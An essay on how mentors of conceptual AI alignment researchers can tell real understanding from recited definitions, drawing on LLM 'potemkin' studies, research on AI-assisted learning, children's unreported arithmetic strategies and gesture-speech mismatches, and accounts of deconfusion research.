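*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what someone in a story believes with how well they use that knowledge. The models are old now, and the gap between the two skills varies a good deal. On one test, a Llama model scored 99.4% for recognising beliefs and 27.5% for applying them. On a second test, the gaps were under nine percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognising beliefs.

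The argument's claims about people are more doubtful. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a haiku understands haikus, but they didn't run the same tests on people. They accept that understanding some concepts takes more than knowing a definition, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. The mathematics students who memorised the definition of a "fine function" and then misread it are good examples of this problem, as is the nine-year-old who knew that light was waves. People probably have potemkins too, though theirs may be more orderly.

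A definition in a mentee's document may now not be the mentee's own. A mentor could once infer that whoever wrote a good definition understood it, because writing it required understanding. If a model wrote the definition, the mentor can't infer that the mentee understands it, whether or not the model understands anything. Better models make the problem worse, because their text contains fewer mistakes for the mentor to notice. MATS had the same difficulty with the applicants it flagged for misusing AI tools.

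AI help can also change what the mentee learns. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without it, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without help. A version that gave hints teachers had helped design, instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

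The polished weekly document that a mentor reads is like the practice score. This evidence suggests it could improve while the mentee's own ability falls behind, though the result for hints shows that much depends on how the mentee uses the tool. Asking a model to attack one's argument is closer to getting a hint than asking it to write the argument. The 17% shouldn't be used as an estimate for conceptual research, which mostly lacks the kind of answers that a tool can give away in school mathematics.

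*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) argues that something similar can happen in writing, using a worked example instead of an experiment. A writer's draft separates an observation, that something keeps recurring, from a claim about its cause. A revision then makes the recurrence itself sound doubtful. Rejecting the revision shows some grasp of the distinction, even if the writer can't say exactly what is wrong, but repeating the sentence the model first gave her does not. If the model also writes the passage connecting a new report to her argument, she may fully understand the passage but miss the understanding she would have gained by making the connection herself.

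Thornley's argument about incomplete preferences depends on the agent having *no preference* between the Fabergé egg and the album without being *indifferent* between them. A mentor could test whether the mentee understands this by changing "has no preference between" to "is indifferent between" in a paragraph of the mentee's document and asking whether the new version is all right. The sentence reads just as smoothly, but a mentee who understands the argument should object.

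### Which checks are worth the trouble

Nguyen proposes, without having tested it, that we become suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good. This can help a mentor decide when to ask another question, but it is a bad guide to what to conclude. In the invented example, people who understand still make clear statements more often than people who don't, even after coaching, so a mentor who marked mentees down for being clear would be wrong more often than one who ignored clarity.

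The easiest way to check for understanding is to change a premise. Suppose the tea drinker with circular preferences will swap drinks but won't pay to do so. A mentee who is only reciting the argument may still say that a trader can drain the drinker's money, while one who understands it will notice that the trader gets nothing and the drinker loses only time.

A mentor can also try the trick with the metal plate by saying, "We trained the CoinRun agent with coins scattered around the levels, and it still runs past them to the wall. Why?" The answer "goal misgeneralization" is a password here, because varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem in the published experiments. A better answer is "I wouldn't have expected that. Are you sure about the training levels?" The mentor should admit the trick afterwards and use it rarely, or the mentee will start to doubt every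 question instead of thinking about it. The support for this kind of check comes from argument and stories like Yudkowsky's, and there seems to be no study of how well it distinguishes people who understand agency from people who don't.

*Unseen cases* are better supported. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* cites a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and her colleagues, in which students who related the steps of a worked solution to principles gained knowledge they could use on later problems and relied less on the examples. The haiku example shows why one case can be enough. If a mentee's misunderstanding is consistent, the mentor needs only one case where the wrong and right readings lead to different verdicts, as in the near-miss pairs described earlier. Cases where both readings lead to the same verdict can't reveal the misunderstanding, however many the mentor tries.

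Asking about an unseen case works less well if a language model is answering. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to give a correct definition and classify several examples correctly. Passing made only a modest difference to whether the model then got ten further examples right. So a correct answer that a mentee emails back the next day, which a model could have written, is weaker evidence of understanding than one the mentee works out at the whiteboard.

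*Talking without AI help* deals with that problem, and the Turkish experiment supports it indirectly, since only the unaided exam showed that the students with the chat tool had fallen behind. But delivery affects judgment again in conversation, so a warm, quick speaker may be rated higher than they should be. Written notes, which guard against the halo effect, may also reduce this bias if the mentor keeps them in plain words and judges them later. This is a guess based on Ware and Williams, whose students were better at telling full lectures from thinner ones when the delivery was flat.

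*Delayed retests* have good general support from research on memory. Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork concluded in a 2015 review that performance during practice is a poor guide to what people will remember or be able to use later. A mentee who explains an argument well at the end of a meeting has just heard it, so the mentor will learn more by returning to it three weeks later. Repeating the same question would partly test memory for the wording, so it helps to ask about a new case. But nobody appears to have tested how much a delay improves judgements about conceptual research. The mentee will also have read and talked to people in those three weeks, so a good answer doesn't show when the mentee came to understand the argument.

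The evidence is thinnest for *a second mentor with a different vocabulary*, although the reasoning is attractive. If a listener stops asking questions because they already have a category for a phrase, someone without that category should keep asking. An economist who hears that a system "has a goal" may ask what it would give up to reach it. A biologist may ask how the goal got there. To answer, the mentee has to put the idea in other words, which is hard to do if they have only memorised a sentence. The risk is that the second mentor mistakes unfamiliar words for unclear thought, which would be unfair to a mentee who has learned only one way of talking.

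Extending the earlier numbers shows roughly how much a good check helps. Suppose that 70% of mentees who understand pass a case they haven't seen before, but only 15% of those who don't understand pass. Suppose also that, among mentees with the same understanding, showing the sign makes no difference to the chance of passing. If the mentor gives the case only to the 73 coached mentees who show the sign, about 17 of the 24 who understand will pass, along with about 7 of the 49 who don't. About 70% of those who pass will then be mentees who understand, compared with 33% of everyone given the case.

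If the mentor ignores the sign and gives the unseen case to all 100 mentees, 21 of the 30 who understand will pass, as will about 10 or 11 of the other 70. The chance that a mentee who passes understands is then 67%, nearly as high as when the mentor tests only those who show the sign, and the mentor finds four more people who understand. So once mentees have learned to produce a sign, it is a poor way to decide whom to question further. Testing everyone still misses 9 of the 30 who understand, because they fail the unseen case.

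## Understanding that cannot yet be stated

Real people can know more than they manage to say, like the nine invented mentees who understood the topic but failed the unseen case. A mentor who judges by signs will then miss real progress. Some of the clearest evidence of such unstated knowledge comes from children doing arithmetic.

### A shortcut the children didn't report

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the fives cancel and answer 18. To tell which method a child had used, the researchers timed each answer, watched for signs of counting, and then asked the child how they had done it (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*). A child who answered within four seconds without visibly counting had been too quick to do the sum. If that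 child still claimed to have added and subtracted, the researchers recorded an unconscious use of the shortcut.

Of the 39 German children tested, the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions continued in the study. Almost 90% of them found the shortcut unconsciously before they could report it. Their solution times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds over the three problems before their first unreported shortcut to under three seconds on the problem where they first used it.

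One group had four sessions containing only problems that cancel. On the three problems just before these children first described the shortcut, they used it without saying so 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. Most children could describe the shortcut within five problems of first using it, so they didn't lack the vocabulary.

Perhaps some of the children knew what they were doing, and said "I added them" because that is what you are supposed to do in arithmetic. The researchers would then be wrong to call the insight unconscious. Whether it was unconscious matters less to a mentor, because either way what the children said lagged behind what they could do. A mentee may also keep quiet about a half-formed idea and give the standard answer.

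Siegler and a colleague later wrote a computer simulation of the discovery. The program can describe a method only after the total time it has spent using that method passes a threshold. Because the shortcut is so fast, the program has to use it several times first. They designed the program to reproduce the children's results, so its success is weak evidence that children work this way. But if the simulation is roughly right, a mentor might do better to give a struggling mentee more cases to work on than to keep asking for an explanation.

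### Hands that disagree with speech

In a 1986 study, Ruth Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow asked children aged five to eight whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it from a tall glass into a wide dish. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993), in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition*, describe a child who said the dish was lower than the glass while showing with her hands that it was also wider. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) point out that what children convey with their hands often appears nowhere in their speech.

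About 46% of the children in the 1986 study often produced such mismatches, and they were more likely than the others to benefit from teaching. The researchers counted a child as having learned only if the child gave a correct reason that they hadn't given before the lesson. This precaution was important because children with partial knowledge in some earlier studies had started ahead and made no more progress than anyone else, yet had seemed especially ready to learn.

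A follow-up in 1988 tested children aged nine and ten on problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4, and all of them got every problem wrong at first. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, report that after teaching, 8 of the 13 children with many mismatches succeeded (62%), compared with 6 of the other 24 (25%). A teacher who had picked out only the children with many mismatches would have missed 6 of the 14 who were ready.

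The idea a child expressed in gesture wasn't always right. One boy said he had added 5, 3 and 4 but pointed at all four numbers, as if he had added them all, and both methods are wrong. Readiness seemed to go with having two ideas about the same problem, so a mentor who senses that a mentee has an unspoken idea shouldn't assume it is a good one.

The result also depends on whether researchers count explanations without gestures. Suppose a child gives six explanations: two with a mismatch, one where hands and speech agree, and three without gestures. Mismatches make up 33% of all the explanations but 67% of those with gestures. When another group of researchers studied 15-year-olds and left out explanations without gestures, mismatches didn't predict learning. Perry and colleagues found that leaving them out also weakened the effect in their own data, to 53% against 38%, a difference that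 could easily be chance. They argue that an explanation without gestures expresses one idea and should be counted as such. Their argument is sensible, but an effect that was found in 37 children and depends this much on the counting method is no reason for mentors to start watching people's hands.

### From arithmetic to agency

These studies show that some learners can use an idea, or begin to consider one, before they can report it. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens to adults doing conceptual research. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues note that adults also produce mismatches, but this doesn't show that those adults are about to learn something.

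Siegler and Stern could recognise an insight the children couldn't yet explain because they already knew the shortcut and that it gives the right answer. A mentor has no known answer to check against. If a mentee instantly says that a thermostat has no goals but can't explain why, the speed may come from insight or from habit. The children also needed only a few more problems before they could explain what they were doing, whereas a researcher may struggle for months.

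Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow (1997) wrote that little was known, even with children, about how teachers judge when a learner is ready. One method from this research seems worth borrowing. In a 1989 study by Curt Acredolo and his colleagues, three puppets gave different answers to a question, and children rated how likely each answer was to be right. Many children who had consistently given the wrong answer on the standard test thought the right one was defensible. A mentor could likewise offer three accounts of why the CoinRun agent ran to the wall and ask how plausible each one is, instead of asking for the mentee's view. A mentee who can't yet defend a new idea may still be able to rate it as 40% likely to be right.

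A mentor can also compare what a mentee says with how they sort cases. Suppose a mentee defines an agent as anything that plans, but leaves a route-finding app off their list of agents. The mentor can ask what the app is missing. This is easier to answer than "What do you mean by agency?", and the answer may be the idea the mentee hasn't managed to state.

### Work that nobody knew how to use

Shimi gives an adult example from his doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, which studies how separate computers can solve problems together. Researchers in that field usually publish new algorithms, impossibility proofs, or new models. Shimi instead took an existing formalism that was supposed to generalise the more familiar models, worked out the missing connection between them, and explained what the generalisation left out. He says his advisers were "curious if not impressed", and that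 he, his advisers, his reviewers and his colleagues didn't really know what to do with the work.

It took him a long time to recognise that he had been doing deconfusion, even though he had read Soares's description of the idea several times.

Shimi's difficulty was different from the children's. He could state and prove his results, and he published several papers, but he couldn't say what kind of contribution they made. The only paper accepted by the field's most prestigious conference was the one that didn't follow his unusual approach. A supervisor who went by conference acceptances would have steered him away from the work he now thinks he was suited to. However, this is his own account, written after he had found a use for the skill, and people whose unclassifiable work led nowhere have less reason to write about it.

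The learner who commented on *Alignment research exercises* had a similar problem before there were any results. The learner wanted to protect half-formed ideas from words like "objective" and "reward", and said that the worry had "become quite a block". Trying to ignore the standard assumptions took constant vigilance, and working alone made it harder to keep up with the field. The learner suggested treating the standard terms as a role, with a clearly marked start and finish. A mentor could try this by spending half an hour with the mentee on a problem in the usual vocabulary, then half an hour in which neither person may use it.

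### What it costs to ask for clarity early

In *Please don't throw your mind away*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) describes a kind of conversation he often has with newcomers to AI risk research. The newcomer in his dialogue is studying machine learning because it seems useful, and has stopped thinking about animal behaviour, which they love. Benson-Tilsen worries that people in this position learn to follow only thoughts they can justify. He thinks a mind knows things about what is worth thinking about that its owner can't put into words, and that it sometimes has to work "without requiring a legible justification", meaning one that others can easily follow and check.

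He gives several reasons why the demand is harmful. Many ideas are provisional at first because nobody has made them explicit or connected them to anything else, and people need to play with them before they can use them. Interrupting this play may teach people to stop attempting it, as a toddler might stop building if someone knocked over every tower three blocks high. A person who has to justify each line of thought by its results must either drop the ones they can't justify or invent a justification. In mentoring, inventing one is worse, because the mentor then hears a clear reason that had nothing to do with the mentee's thinking.

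A mentor can make this demand without meaning to. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who advises newcomers to leave plenty of time for other interests, but gets excited only when they describe a plan to save the world. A mentor who says that vague ideas are welcome, but takes notes only when the mentee says something precise, sends the same message.

One reader of the essay objected that nearly all its examples of play involved mathematics and physics, which already impress people in this field. Another disliked the essay at first, but returned to it a year or two later and recognised their own habit of asking whether every new idea served the goal. They had rejected most ideas this way and trimmed the rest to fit.

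The essay offers arguments and experience but no measurements. It is also mainly about having to justify a topic, whereas the four signs concern how someone talks about a topic they have already chosen. The two demands overlap when an idea is barely formed, which is also when Shimi's warning about formalizing too early applies. But Benson-Tilsen says, in a reply to a reader, that serious play can include harsh feedback from a mentor.

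### When progress looks like regress

In September a mentee says confidently that a chess program has goals and a thermostat doesn't. In November the same mentee hesitates over both, avoids the word "goal", and says, "I don't know whether it matters that the program could never have been given a different aim." The mentee has got worse on most of the four signs.

The mentee may hesitate because they now have two ideas in mind instead of one. According to Perry and colleagues, children whose gestures and speech disagreed were worse at remembering a list of words while they solved the addition problems, presumably because considering two methods took effort. The mentee may have stopped using the word "goal" after noticing that it covered two different things, and may not have found replacements yet. The admission of ignorance is probably the best evidence of the three. Shimi observes that confused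 people usually have only a nagging feeling that something is wrong, and that stating the confusion clearly is already part of removing it.

New understanding also comes and goes. When the children in Siegler and Stern's study returned a week after first reporting the shortcut, the share using it was below 35% on each of the first four problems but above 90% by the end of the session. Siegler's general view, as summarised in Science News' *Learning in Waves*, is that old and new strategies coexist for a while, with some used more over time and others less. So a mentee who makes a good distinction one week and fails to make it the next hasn't necessarily lost it.

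The children who had practised only on problems that cancel used the shortcut more than the others did, including on problems where it gives the wrong answer, such as A + B + B. A mentee who has just learned that behaviour doesn't establish what a system wants may similarly start objecting to every sentence with "wants" in it, which is annoying but may still be an improvement.

In a single meeting, confusion can look the same as understanding that the mentee cannot yet state. Over several meetings, a mentor can check whether the mentee's doubts become narrower. The two invented mentees below begin with the same doubt.

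| Meeting | Doubts that narrow | Doubts that drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I no longer know what a goal is." | "I no longer know what a goal is." |
| 2 | "I'm happy with the chess program. My trouble is with systems that do whatever you ask." | "Maybe goals need consciousness, or maybe everything has them." |
| 3 | "If the request sets the aim, is it the system's goal or the user's?" | "I'm not sure 'system' is the right word either." |

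By the third meeting, the first mentee has settled some cases and can say what the remaining ones have in common, while the second has only moved from one doubt to another. But the second mentee's last remark could also be the start of a better way to divide up the subject, like the one the learner doing Ngo's exercises was trying to protect. The mentor can ask which earlier case becomes easier without the word "system". If the mentee still can't name one after several weeks, confusion is the more likely explanation.

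It helps to keep a fixed list of, say, ten systems and to ask every few weeks which ones the mentee can't decide about. The number may rise before it falls. When researchers followed children through lessons on the addition problems, the children typically began by expressing the same wrong method in speech and gesture, went through a period when the two didn't match, and ended by expressing the right method in both. A mentee might similarly be unsure about two systems in September, seven in November and three in January. Someone who compared only the first two counts would conclude that the mentoring had done harm. A falling count doesn't prove progress either, because a mentee can also become less unsure by adopting a bad definition and applying it firmly.

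### How long a mentor should wait

One objection is that nobody can check an insight the mentee can't state. A mentee might say "I have something, but I can't say it yet" whether or not they have an insight. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues point out that readiness to learn, taken by itself, is visible only after the teaching has worked. A mentor who relies on readiness can excuse any amount of silence by saying the mentee isn't ready yet, and will probably do so more often for mentees they like.

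An unstated insight is also of little use to anyone else. Colleagues can't correct it or build on it, and the field loses it if the mentee leaves. Shimi calls the product of deconfusion a *handle* because it gives people something to take hold of, criticise and change.

So the allowance needs a time limit, but the mentee doesn't have to produce a definition to meet it. Shimi also counts a story or a list of representative examples as a handle, and a mentor could ask for one of these within, say, six weeks.

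A rough test needs only a list of examples. The mentee sorts 20 systems into agents and non-agents without explaining why. A colleague studies 12 of the verdicts and predicts the other eight. Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven right only about 3.5% of the time, so a colleague who does this has probably picked up a pattern. For comparison, a second colleague predicts the same eight without seeing any verdicts. If they do equally well, the mentee's verdicts are just what most people would say. This suggested test can show that the mentee has a consistent idea that someone else can learn, but not that the idea is worth having.

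The mentee may still be right even if the six weeks produce nothing that another person can use. The mentor can let them keep working on the idea for a few hours a week, while the rest of the project moves to something they can discuss. But when writing a reference, the mentor shouldn't count an insight as progress if nobody else has been able to examine it.
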